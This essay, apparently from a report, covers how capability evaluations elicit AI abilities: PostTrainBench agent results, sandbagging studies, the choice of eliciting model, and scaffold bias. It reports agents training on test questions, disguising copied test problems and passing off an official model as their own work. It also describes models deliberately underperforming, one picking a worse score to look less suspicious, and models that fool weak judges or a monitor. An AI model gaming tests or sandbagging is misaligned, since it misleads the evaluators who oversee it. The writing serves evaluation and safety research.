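*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent can do the engineer's job of improving a base model, which has learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. Each agent received a base model and a test on which to improve it. The agent had internet access and ten hours on one H100, a high-end graphics processor, and had to find its own data and write its own code. The benchmark paired four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, with each of seven tests, for 28 combinations. A judge model looked for cheating, and any run it flagged received the untouched base model's score.

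In one ten-hour run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B's score on HumanEval, a test of short Python programs. It measured a starting score of zero on a small sample, found a public dataset and wrote a filter to exclude HumanEval problems. Its first training run used about 203,000 examples and was only 38% complete when it hit a time limit nearly six hours in. The agent then cut the dataset to 20,000 examples and fixed a missing configuration file, after which Gemma scored 28.7%. A last training run with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The agent had spent more than half of its time on a job that was too big to finish, which was a mistake in planning rather than coding.

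The best agent overall was Claude Opus 4.6. The table compares its results with those of the untouched models, the same models given a few worked examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting), and the versions their developers had trained to follow instructions. The weighted average gives more weight to tests on which the developers' training improved scores less.

| Test | Untouched | Few-shot prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official version |
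|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
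| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Opus 4.6 tripled the untouched models' average score, but that average was so low that it was easy to beat. The untouched models got 8.5% on GPQA, where guessing would get 25%, so they must often have answered in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. Rank and colleagues expect an agent to raise the average from 7.5% to around 30% fairly easily, just by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers, which would fix what METR calls spurious failures.

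Few-shot prompting is the more demanding comparison, and the agent's lead over it comes entirely from function calling, in which a model has to write a correctly formed command for another program. On the other six tests, ten hours of training by one of the best agents of early 2026 did about as well as a handful of examples in a prompt, and on programming it did clearly worse. Most of the other agents didn't reach the few-shot average. An evaluator who assumed fine-tuning always elicits more than prompting would have done much more work and reported lower scores.

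These agents were far more capable than their targets. Opus 4.6 could have solved nearly all of the school maths problems itself, but the targets it trained scored less than half as high as the official versions. An agent can evidently be much better at a task than its target and still train the target poorly.

### Skill, computation and persistence

The agents had much less processor time than the developers of the official versions they are compared with. Rank and colleagues estimate that a developer's instruction training takes thousands of hours, while the agents had ten. The official versions' scores are also a poor measure of full elicitation. A developer may have trained a small model on the output of a larger one, which adds ability instead of eliciting it, and official versions have to perform well on many kinds of task, while the agents could specialise.

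Training a model for a single test sometimes produced a higher score than the developer's own version. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's version, and an agent brought SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84%. On GPQA, an agent-trained Gemma scored 33% and the official one 31%, a difference well within the noise for a test of 448 questions. Improving one model on several tests at once is closer to a developer's goal, and *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) sets its agents this task.

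Comparisons between agents are better evidence of skill, because every agent had the same ten hours. With the same scaffold, Opus 4.5 scored 17.1% and Qwen3 Max scored 7.4%. Many of Qwen3 Max's runs ended within three hours without producing a usable model. The scaffold can matter just as much. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% with OpenAI's own scaffold, but 7.7% in a single run with an open-source one. Testing only the open-source scaffold would have led to the conclusion that this agent could elicit almost nothing.

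Later agents show how much of the original shortfall came from a lack of skill. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists official results from version 1.1 of the benchmark, including 28.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, 32.0% for Kimi K3 and 33.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.6 had finished 27.9 points below the official models. Opus 4.8 recovered 10.6 of those points in the same ten hours, so at least that much improvement was possible in the time Opus 4.6 had. The remaining 17 points could reflect differences in skill, computation or training that adds ability. The estimate is rough because version 1.1 also tightened the rules against cheating.

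On some targets the gap has become smaller still. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results for a model that the baseline scores show to be SmolLM3-3B. GPT-5.6 Sol's version scored 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for the official version and 4.5% for the untouched model. It beat the official version on function calling and came within 3 points of it on science and health advice, but was far behind on creative writing, with 14% against 49%.

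More time would not have helped every agent. Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at ten. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex usually finished within two or three hours. Rank and colleagues tried a twenty-hour limit but dropped the experiment because agents often stopped before the tenth hour. The agents that wrote prompts had also stopped before using up their budgets.

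### Training on the test

Some of the agents cheated. In the later and larger part of the evaluation, the judge model raised 23 flags for using test material, across five agents. MiniMax M2.5 trained its target on all 448 GPQA questions, ten times over, and left a comment in the code about overfitting to them. Opus 4.6 received 12 of the flags over 84 runs, mostly on HumanEval. In one case it copied test problems and added a suffix to the function names, which made them harder to recognise. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's official version of the model as its own work.

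GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent that produced the 89% score on function calling, trained three of the four base models on that test's questions. The file containing them is labeled "train", and the agent often did not identify them as test questions. Any run the judge flagged should have received the base model's score, so the judge presumably did not flag the 89% run, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can make mistakes.

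If nobody notices that a training run is contaminated, a capability evaluation can make the target look more capable than it is. If the evaluator does notice and falls back on the untouched model's score, as the benchmark's rules require, the target looks less capable than it is, because that score leaves out what uncontaminated training would have achieved. The benchmark is right to penalise the agent, but an evaluator who wants to measure the target's capability needs to run the training again with the test questions out of the agent's reach.

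Opus 4.6 performed best and broke the rules most often, which Rank and colleagues take as a sign that more capable agents find more ways to break them. One agent is weak evidence for that, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which performed second best, was never flagged for a violation.

### What helps weaker agents

Written instructions from people can supply some of the skill that models lack. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents workflows that record how experienced engineers prepare data, run training, evaluate the result and keep notes. For example, the agent has to inspect the test's real format before building a dataset and try a small run before a large one. With these workflows, GPT-5.4's score on PostTrainBench rose from 23.2% to 26.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is weaker at this work, gained about twice as much, from 12.1% to 19.6%.

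The workflows seem to work best together. With Qwen3-4B as the target, GPT-5.4 scored 26.7% without them and 32.6% with all of them, but only 20.2% when Yu and colleagues removed just the training workflow. That drop is large enough to suggest that partial guidance can be worse than none, though chance may account for some of it, since scores on this benchmark vary a good deal between runs.

Written guidance is not enough for agents below some level of capability. Yu and colleagues also tried smaller agents, such as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which performed poorly. To measure how small agents do, Gao and colleagues gave every agent the AutoTrainess workflows and then fine-tuned two small agents on records of stronger models doing this kind of work. The table shows each agent's score, in how many of the 28 combinations of base model and test it completed at least one training run, and in how many its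 final model beat the original base model.

| Agent | Score | Completed a training run | Improved the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7.72 | 10 | 1 |
| Same model after fine-tuning | 16.46 | 24 | 15 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.08 | 15 | 11 |
| Same model after fine-tuning | 29.95 | 28 | 26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.80 | 28 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36.36 | 28 | – |

The base models average 7.53% without further training, so the 9-billion-parameter agent elicited almost nothing before its own fine-tuning. The same models average 51% after their developers' training, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash raised them to 36% in the time available. This is the clearest case so far of an unskilled eliciting model making its targets look incapable. The agent's score also understates the damage from its training, because the benchmark raises any result below the base model's score to that score.

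A failure like this is easy to spot, because an evaluator who reads the logs will see that no training run finished in 18 of the 28 cases and won't mistake that for a limit of the target. A run that looks competent but uses badly chosen data is harder to catch. GPT-5.4 often trained on only a few hundred examples and didn't change the setting that controls when a model ends its answer, so its targets rambled. It made 586 training runs, 112 of which brought an improvement, and finished below GLM-5.2, which made 140.

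Fine-tuning greatly improved the agents. Gao and colleagues turned published research into 281 practice tasks and had stronger models work on them. They kept the 324 sessions that avoided known bad habits and improved the target. After training on these, the 35-billion-parameter agent slightly outscored GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2. On a shorter version of the benchmark, scored by how much of the gap to the official models an agent closes, the agent reached 53% when sessions had to meet both criteria and at most 31% when they had to meet only one.

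Training an agent on successful elicitation sessions teaches it most about abilities that are already fairly easy to elicit. Sessions on difficult mathematics rarely produced an improvement, so the filter removed most of them and the agent had little to learn from. The agent made no measurable progress on competition maths in the shorter benchmark. This weakness matters for dangerous capabilities because evaluators worry most about the ones nobody has managed to elicit.

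Part of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's lead isn't elicitation. In 10 of its 28 runs, it trained the target on a larger model's answers, mostly for health advice and creative writing, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. The rules allow this, but it adds ability to the target. Future scores will not be directly comparable with these, because version 1.2 of the benchmark leaves out function calling, the test that gave Opus 4.6 its whole lead over few-shot prompting. *RSI-Prime* (2026), another attempt to train a model to train models, uses version 1.2.

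Even the smallest agent in these experiments had more than twice as many parameters as its largest target. Gao and colleagues note that they have not yet had their agents train an improved version of themselves, let alone a stronger model. The results show that an agent's low skill can leave much of a target's capability unelicited even in this easier setting, but they don't directly measure how a weaker agent would do with a frontier target.

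### Choosing the training settings

An eliciting model needs less skill when people decide the data and the scoring. *LLMZERO* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) took this approach to reinforcement learning, with a program scoring the target's attempts at each problem. The agent chose only the settings, such as the learning rate and the maximum answer length. After each stage, it read the training curves, worked out what had gone wrong, and could resume from any earlier saved version of the target with new settings. A second agent checked every 15 minutes for runs that were not making progress and stopped 62% of them.

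On four sets of specialist questions, with Qwen3-4B as the target, the agent beat a grid search, which mechanically tries preset combinations, by 6% to 15% in relative terms. On questions about biology papers, the untrained model scored 31.6%, the grid search reached 39.0% and the agent reached 42.6%, so the grid search achieved about two thirds of the agent's gain. On WildSci, a set of science questions, the grid search and a standard recipe both left the model slightly below its untrained score of 53.6%, while the agent raised it to 58.5%. An evaluator who relied on the recipe there would have concluded that training could not bring out any more capability.

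Fang and colleagues also let Claude Opus 4.6 plan the training without their search procedure. It did somewhat worse on all four sets and cost $3,545 in model calls, compared with $48 for the procedure. The cost limited it to fewer rounds, but even with about the same number of rounds it did no better than the procedure. As in the AutoTrainess workflows, structure supplied by people partly substituted for the agent's skill. However, each search with the procedure took about 4,000 to 10,000 processor hours, at least 400 times what an agent gets in PostTrainBench.

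Nine kinds of chemistry problem stayed at 0% under every method. Most of them ask for an improved molecule in a standard text notation. Fang and colleagues conclude that a model of this size lacks the skill and that no training strategy could elicit it. Their experiment can't establish that, because every method used the same kind of reinforcement learning, which reinforces the better of the target's own attempts. If no attempt ever earns a reward, there is nothing to reinforce, whichever agent picks the settings. The zeros may well reflect the limits of a small model, but they could also result from the training method. Training the model on a few hundred correct answers before reinforcement learning would help distinguish these explanations.

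## Targets that hold back, and the choice of eliciting model

A target may also fail a task because it is sandbagging, meaning that it isn't trying. The experiments described so far assume that the target does its best with whatever prompt, scaffold or training data it receives, and sandbagging undermines that assumption. It also complicates the choice of eliciting model, because a stronger one usually gets more out of a cooperative target but may have its own reasons to underperform.

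### Why a better scaffold may bring out nothing

A sandbagging target adjusts its effort based on what it infers about the test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a likely motive. A model that recognises a test of, say, cyberattack skills may underperform because it expects a high score to lead to more scrutiny, retraining or withdrawal from use.

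Let *q* be the chance that the target tries, *c* its average score when it tries, and *w* its average score when it holds back. The evaluator then sees

*s* = *qc* + (1 − *q*)*w*

Better scaffolds mostly raise *c*. Suppose that with a plain prompt the target tries 90% of the time, scoring 60% when it tries and 10% when it holds back. Its average score is 55%. A better scaffold raises *c* to 80%, but it looks so much like a test that the target tries only half the time. The average falls to 45%, and an eliciting model that keeps only changes that raise the average will discard the better scaffold. If the target never tries, the average stays at 10% however good the scaffold is.

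Repeated attempts help less too, since a target that holds back because of the kind of test it is taking will probably do so every time. The eliciting model can also misread the transcripts. If it mistakes a deliberate error for a gap in knowledge, it will add explanations the target doesn't need.

*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) provides evidence that the prompt alone can make a target hold back. Models underperformed more when the researchers used prompts designed to heighten their awareness of being tested. An eliciting model could accidentally cause the same effect, for instance by telling the target that the exercise measures dangerous capabilities. The exception was writing code, where models stated in their reasoning that they intended to underperform but then wrote correct code.

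### Models with known hidden abilities

An evaluator who sees a low score usually can't check whether the target is holding back. Researchers therefore test elicitation techniques on models trained to perform poorly on a task unless the prompt contains a password. They use the password to get the model's full score, then measure how much of that score a technique recovers without it.

Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, used such models to compare prompting, fine-tuning and steering (changing the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text). They tested an ordinary password-protected model and a version built to better resist elicitation. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability of both models, but steering failed. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked on the more resistant model. Combining techniques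 seemed to help, and they recommend fine-tuning wherever an evaluator can do it.

The steering result is less settled than the others, because an earlier version of *The Elicitation Game* reported that steering succeeded on multiple-choice questions. The code result also seems to conflict with the finding that models wrote correct code despite intending to underperform, but the two experiments studied different kinds of underperformance. Underperformance induced by a prompt did not carry over to code, while underperformance that researchers trained into the model was hardest to remove on code. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a coding or hacking test is safe from sandbagging.

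Other changes inside the model may work better than steering. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that switching off certain attention heads, the components that pass information between words, recovered more of the hidden ability than steering did and left honest performance almost intact. The researchers chose the heads whose connections changed most. Finding them presumably requires comparing the model's honest and sandbagging states, and an evaluator may not know how to get the model to answer honestly. But the method needs access to the weights rather than a skilled prompt writer, so the weakness of the eliciting model would matter less.

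AISI tested how well people can detect sandbagging under time pressure. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests, and a second team tried to find them. The second team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It caught one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three that weren't sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it still classified only two of the five correctly.

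Recovering the hidden ability was much easier than detecting that a model was hiding it. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration from the test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so an increase was not a reliable sign of sandbagging. This hardly matters to an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do, because the higher score is more informative whether the model was sandbagging or just needed an example.

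The demonstrations had to come from the test itself, since training on other tasks or against refusals didn't work. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote them, and it was stronger than the target, Llama 3.3 70B, so the experiment doesn't show that a weaker model could have written a good enough demonstration. Taylor and colleagues used the demonstrations to stand in for a small number written by people. An expert could probably write one for many dangerous tasks, but nobody could write one for an ability beyond any available expert.

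### Training under a weaker supervisor

In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) tested whether weaker models can get full performance out of a stronger one that is sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. The target was a sandbagging version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, and the tasks were Olympiad mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming.

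The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* describes the set-up. The target gave plausible but wrong answers up to 90% of the time. The supervisors were GPT-4o mini and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and the team trying to recover the target's abilities also had ten verified answers. The team that prepared the target knew what training it would face and could plan for it, which should make the results conservative.

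Ryd and colleagues trained the target either by imitation, on the supervisor's answers, or by reinforcement learning, where the target writes its own answers and the supervisor decides which to reward. The table gives The Decoder's figures for how much of the target's full performance each method recovered. These percentages are not comparable with the performance gap recovered, which is measured from the supervisor's score.

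| Training | Full performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Imitating GPT-4o mini | 85–94% |
| Imitating Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 40% |
| Imitating ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| Reinforcement learning alone, mathematics | no real gain in nearly all runs |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 88–99% |

Reinforcement learning alone failed because the target learned to write wrong answers that convinced its judge, so its reward rose while its accuracy didn't. This problem is hard to escape. Suppose, for example, that the target answers 100 questions and gets only 2 right because it is holding back. The judge accepts both right answers, but it also accepts a fifth of the 98 wrong ones, or about 20. Wrong answers then earn about ten times as many rewards as right ones, so training mostly makes the target better at writing convincing wrong answers.

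Now suppose imitation comes first and raises the number of right answers to 50. The same judge then accepts 50 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so training pushes the target towards the right ones. The judge's approval is now useful because the target gives right answers more often. Imitation can do this even when many of the supervisor's answers are wrong, because it mainly serves to break the target's habit of underperforming. Reinforcement learning can then take the target past the supervisor's level. With Llama 3.1 8B as the supervisor on mathematics, the two steps together recovered 88%, more than twice as much as imitation alone.

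According to The Decoder, the same order of training also worked on a target that had already learned to deceive its supervisor. Imitation made the target worse at deceiving, and reinforcement learning could then bring out real improvements.

Training the target to imitate the ten verified answers worked well. Ten answers can't teach a model Olympiad mathematics, so nearly all of the 83–99% must be ability that the target already had. This is cleaner evidence of elicitation than most fine-tuning experiments provide, because their training data may also add knowledge. Reinforcement learning on the same ten problems failed because the target hardly ever produced a correct answer, so there was nothing to reward. Fang and colleagues' chemistry problems that stayed at 0% under reinforcement learning would look the same if the target had been holding back, although nothing suggests that it was.

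On these tasks, ten trustworthy answers could elicit more capability than many answers from a very weak model. An evaluator with a weak eliciting model and a few hours of an expert's time should probably have the expert write worked answers rather than improve the eliciting model's prompts.

### When the target can tell training from use

The recovery depends on the target being unable to tell whether it is in training or in use. A target that can tell can answer correctly during training, which leaves nothing to correct, and resume sandbagging afterwards. The Decoder reports that when the researchers gave the target this awareness and used the very weak supervisor, recovery fell from 88% to 36% on mathematics and from 99% to 60% on science. In some runs, imitation reduced the sandbagging as before, but reinforcement learning brought part of it back, because the target learned to answer correctly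 in training while keeping its ability to sandbag in use.

This is a bigger problem for a developer who wants reliable work from the model than for an evaluator who wants to measure its abilities. A target that answers correctly during training has shown that it can do the task. An evaluator who knows the answers to some fresh questions can score the target on them inside the training set-up and use that score as the measurement. If the evaluator had only a weak judge's approval, they couldn't distinguish good answers from convincing wrong ones.

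Nobody knows how well these results carry over to a model that starts sandbagging on its own. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-protected models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. Underperformance that researchers train into a model is often shallow, and sometimes even training on unrelated text removes it. If almost any training would have worked, success is weak evidence for the particular method. A model with a reason to hide an ability might work out what the training is for and hold back during training too.

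The difference could also go the other way, because a model that has to plan its underperformance may reveal the plan in its written reasoning, while a model with a trained-in habit has no such plan to reveal. The tasks in Ryd and colleagues' experiment were also short, with a single answer each. In a hacking exercise lasting hours, the target could fail in ways much harder to distinguish from bad luck, such as reading the wrong file at a crucial moment.

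### What a developer can rule out

Developers' own reports contain a little evidence of sandbagging that nobody deliberately induced. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model, describes one case from a test of AI research ability. The model had several submissions with unfairly good scores, and it deliberately chose a worse-scoring one to look less suspicious. A single transcript doesn't establish a general tendency.

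In the same update, Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could carry out a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. On SHADE-Arena, one of the tests it used, earlier models had almost never succeeded when they reasoned at length, and Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. Optimising the prompts didn't significantly raise the rate, and a version of the model trained to comply with harmful requests did slightly worse. Anthropic did no fine-tuning specific to the task, and concluded that it could not rule out sandbagging.

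In the experiments with planted sandbagging, fine-tuning on the task was more reliable than prompting. Anthropic left fine-tuning out, however, because it expected the obvious method, training the model against a monitor that reads its reasoning, to produce unrealistically good concealment. That would add ability rather than reveal it. Anthropic suggests training the hidden goal into the model instead of stating it in the prompt, so that evaluators could measure concealment in ordinary-looking work.

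Without fine-tuning, Anthropic relied on indirect arguments against sandbagging. Scores on the side tasks rose plausibly from one generation of models to the next, and a sandbagging model would have had to match that trend without leaving a trace in its reasoning. This argument is reasonable, but the older Claude Opus 4.6 did better than Mythos Preview on two other tests, keeping a password secret and performing an action at a very low rate. Anthropic thought sandbagging was an unlikely explanation and remained moderately confident in its results, though less so than for earlier models.

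The argument also covers only deliberate, planned sandbagging. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August report, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that conscious sandbagging would probably be discovered over time. He doubts that a model's simple lack of motivation to do well would be discovered too, and he thinks this already occurs to some extent. The distinction matters less for elicitation than for judging the model's intentions, since either kind of low effort makes the score too low.

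By August, Anthropic considered it possible that its models recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari, 2026) reports the company's statement that models could lower their scores on dangerous-capability tests, either because people told them to or by their own choice. Anthropic plans to make tests more realistic and to keep arguments that don't depend on them, such as those based on monitoring models in use. METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It still recommended investigating the model's awareness of being tested more deeply.

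### A weaker model that evaluators trust

An evaluator of a new frontier model can use a weaker model that it trusts, a copy of the target, or a strong model from another family to do the eliciting. The argument for the weaker model is that it is less able to deceive. The rise from almost zero to 3.8% on SHADE-Arena suggests that each new generation is still getting better at covert action. People have also had longer to study an older model in use.

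Weaker models are less skilled at elicitation, and how much this matters depends heavily on what they have to do. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had a weaker model question stronger ones that were hiding security flaws they had found in code. The weaker model recovered part of the missing performance from some of them and none from the most resistant. The weaker supervisors in Ryd and colleagues' experiment did much better because they supplied training data and judgements instead of prompts. A trusted weak model therefore looks more useful for retraining a suspected sandbagger than for persuading it to try harder.

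Even then, the weak model is easy to fool. When it judged the target's answers without any imitation training beforehand, the target learned to exploit it. Although the weak model was aligned, it couldn't recognise the wrong answers. An evaluator who uses a weak model this way needs some verified answers to check whether accuracy rises with the reward.

### A copy of the target

A copy of the target model is available as soon as the target is, and it has the same general ability. The theory-of-mind experiments showed that a model can build itself a scaffold that raises its score well above its unaided score. A copy can also understand an advanced task and the target's work on it better than an older model could.

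But the copy may share any motive the target has for looking weak. It could write prompts that hint at a test, abandon a scaffold that works, or report that the score has plateaued. None of this would look unusual, because eliciting models with no apparent reason to hold back also stop early and leave budget unused. It is therefore hard to tell from a log whether a copy elicited poorly on purpose, and closer reading may not help.

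The copy's likelihood of holding back depends on why the target does. Anthropic distinguishes coherent misalignment, where a model pursues much the same bad goals in almost every situation, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in particular situations. A coherently misaligned model would probably hold back both as target and as eliciting model. A model that underperforms only when it faces a question about pathogens might improve another model's prompts without holding back, especially if the evaluator doesn't tell it what the test is for.

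A copy also shares the target's blind spots, even when both models are doing their best. If the target never thinks of a certain approach to a chemistry problem, the copy is unlikely to suggest it, so the copy's failure gives the evaluator little evidence beyond the target's own failure.

### A strong model from another family

A different strong model has similar skill but doesn't share the target's weights. It may come up with approaches that the target misses, and it has less obvious reason to protect the target's reputation. But Goel and colleagues found that capable models' mistakes overlap, so it may add less than its separate origin suggests. A developer may also be unwilling to give a competitor's model detailed records of an unreleased system, and the eliciting model might refuse to help bring out a dangerous ability.

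Anthropic says that models which rarely misbehave can help supervise other models, provided that their failures are independent. Suppose two strong models each have a 10% chance of holding back when they do the eliciting. If the causes are unrelated, both hold back 1% of the time. A shared cause could raise that to as much as 10%, in which case using the second model doesn't reduce the risk.

Evaluators can use more than one eliciting model. When a program or a known answer determines the score, an untrusted eliciting model that does poorly mostly wastes money, because the evaluator can keep a higher score from another model. An untrusted model can still inflate the score by cheating or by putting its own knowledge into the scaffold, so someone has to check the winning procedure. Trust matters much more when a model has to judge the answers, because a dishonest judge could reject the target's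 best work, whichever model elicited it. In that case, it makes sense to let several strong models propose prompts and scaffolds, but leave the judging to people or to a trusted model that has verified answers to work from.

A developer's most convenient trusted model is often the target's predecessor, which may be less independent of the target than it looks. Anthropic began shaping Mythos Preview's behaviour by training it on written reasoning from earlier Claude models. If one of those models has a blind spot or tends to give up on certain tasks, the target may have learned the same flaw, and the older model would be unlikely to detect it.

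## How the limit biases measured capability

A weak eliciting model and a sandbagging target both make a score too low, but other faults in an evaluation make it too high. A single test can contain all of them, and the evaluator sees only the total:

measured score = reference capability − elicitation shortfall + selection error + scaffold's own work

The reference capability is the target's best possible score within a stated budget. Selection error arises when an evaluator tries several scaffolds, picks the one with the best score and reports that score. The scaffold's own work means the tasks that its code solved and the target would have failed. Chance also moves any single result up or down, but it averages out over many tasks.

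Suppose a target could reach 60% on a test. Poor elicitation lowers the score by 18 points, selection adds 5 and the scaffold's code adds 6, so the evaluator sees 53%. This is fairly close to 60% only because the errors partly cancel. If the evaluator removes both upward errors but leaves the elicitation as it was, the score drops to 42%, which is further from the target's real ability even though the test has fewer errors.

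The shortfall is the only one of the three errors that always lowers the score, because the reference is the maximum over every procedure within the budget, including the plain prompt. When a scaffold makes a target perform worse than it did unaided, as happened with Gemini 3.5 Flash on some theory-of-mind tests, the shortfall includes that loss.

This holds only if the reference is a maximum. In practice, evaluators often use the best scaffold a person has built, and an eliciting model can beat that. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, the best automated scaffold scored 100% on BigToM, while the human-designed one scored 95%. But code in the scaffold answered nearly all of those questions, so the extra points probably came from the scaffold itself.

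Evaluators often call their results lower bounds. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, notes that METR treats its published measurements this way because better elicitation might raise them. The description is accurate if errors that inflate the scores are small, but readers can't assume they are when a model wrote and chose the scaffold.

### A dangerous model that passes

In a hypothetical test for a dangerous capability, the danger threshold is 50%. The target model could reach 60%, but the eliciting model gets it only to 42%. The evaluator wrongly concludes that the target is safe to deploy, when it can score 10 points above the threshold.

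The verdict depends on whether the shortfall is larger than 10 points, the target's distance above the threshold here. The table shows how often the test would clear this target if a model is cleared when it solves fewer than half of the tasks.

| Shortfall | Expected score | Cleared on 50 tasks | Cleared on 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 60% | 6% of the time | almost never |
| 5 points | 55% | 20% | 1% |
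| 10 points | 50% | 44% | 48% |
| 18 points | 42% | 84% | almost always |

Adding tasks improves the test when weak elicitation lowers the score only slightly. When it lowers the score by 18 points, adding tasks makes the wrong verdict nearly certain, because a larger test measures the lowered score more precisely. The usual error bars would also shrink, since they cover only chance variation and not the shortfall from weak elicitation.

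The evaluator doesn't know that the target could reach 60%. They can conclude from a score of 42% that the target is below the threshold only if they know the shortfall is less than 8 points. Differences between scaffolds are often larger than that. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examines the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults to repair. For models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst was 15.6 points. Repeat submissions of the same scaffold with the same model also differed by a median of 5.4 points, so chance and later changes to the scaffolds account for some of the gap. The best scaffold on a leaderboard may also fall short of the best possible one, which would make the true shortfalls larger.

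### The best of twenty scaffolds

Now suppose an eliciting model writes twenty scaffolds, and with every one of them the target's true success rate is 40%. The evaluator runs all twenty on the same 50 tasks and reports the best result. The standard error of each score is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 0.07, or about 7 points

The highest of twenty independent results lies, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The top-scoring scaffold will therefore score roughly 53%, although it is no better than the other nineteen. There is an 87% chance that at least one of the twenty reaches the 50% threshold, so this evaluator would probably call a harmless model dangerous.

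The calculation overstates the error because it assumes that the twenty results are independent. All the scaffolds are tested on the same 50 tasks, and if those happen to be easy, all the scores rise together and no scaffold stands out. If half of the variance in the scores is shared, the best of the twenty will score about 49%.

Held-out tasks remove the upward bias. The evaluator picks the winning scaffold on the first 50 tasks, runs it on 50 fresh ones and reports only the second score. The winner's luck on the first set doesn't carry over, so its expected score is 40% again. A single result could still fall anywhere from about 26% to 54%, because 50 tasks is a small sample, but it is now as likely to be too low as too high. If the evaluator dislikes the result, tunes further and retests on the same held-out tasks, those tasks become part of the tuning set and the bias can return.

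Picking the best scaffold is still worth doing when the scaffolds' true success rates differ. If those rates vary around 40% with a standard deviation of 7 points, the best of twenty will score about 58% during tuning but have a true rate of about 49%. About half of the apparent gain is real, and the evaluator can measure it by testing the chosen scaffold on fresh tasks.

Selection error in actual experiments can be much smaller than in this example. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, where builders had 195 tuning questions, the best tuning score was on average only 2.1 points above the final score. It was 4.8 points above the final score for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 points below it for Opus 4.7 at low effort.

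Coding and hacking tests are usually smaller and noisier. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses, then repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 22 in one run and 19 in the next with the same harness. Across the models, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median 13% of these tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. They calculate that a test of 45 tasks would detect a true difference of a dozen points between two harnesses only about half the time.

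The same noise can also make an eliciting model discard a better scaffold, so a small tuning set can leave it with a worse scaffold and an inflated score.

### Points that the scaffold earns

Held-out tasks don't correct for work the scaffold does in the target's place, because a rule the eliciting model has written into code will work just as well on new tasks of the same kind.

Suppose the target model would solve 30% of the tasks in a test on its own, and the threshold is 50%. The eliciting model writes code that solves 30% of the tasks outright, independent of whether the target could solve them. The target then solves 30% of the remaining tasks, which is 21% of the whole test, so the measured score is 51%. That is above the threshold, although the target alone would have scored 20 points below it.

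*Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026) gives an example in which the score depends very little on the target model. Its method turns successful routines for using websites into reusable code. On WebArena-Verified, a test of website tasks, three models using the resulting harness each scored between 44.7% and 45.3%. With ordinary tool use, GPT-OSS-120B scored 30.0% and the far smaller Qwen3.5-4B scored 6.7%. The models still had to interpret the tasks and the pages, but someone who saw only the harness scores would conclude that these two models were equally capable.

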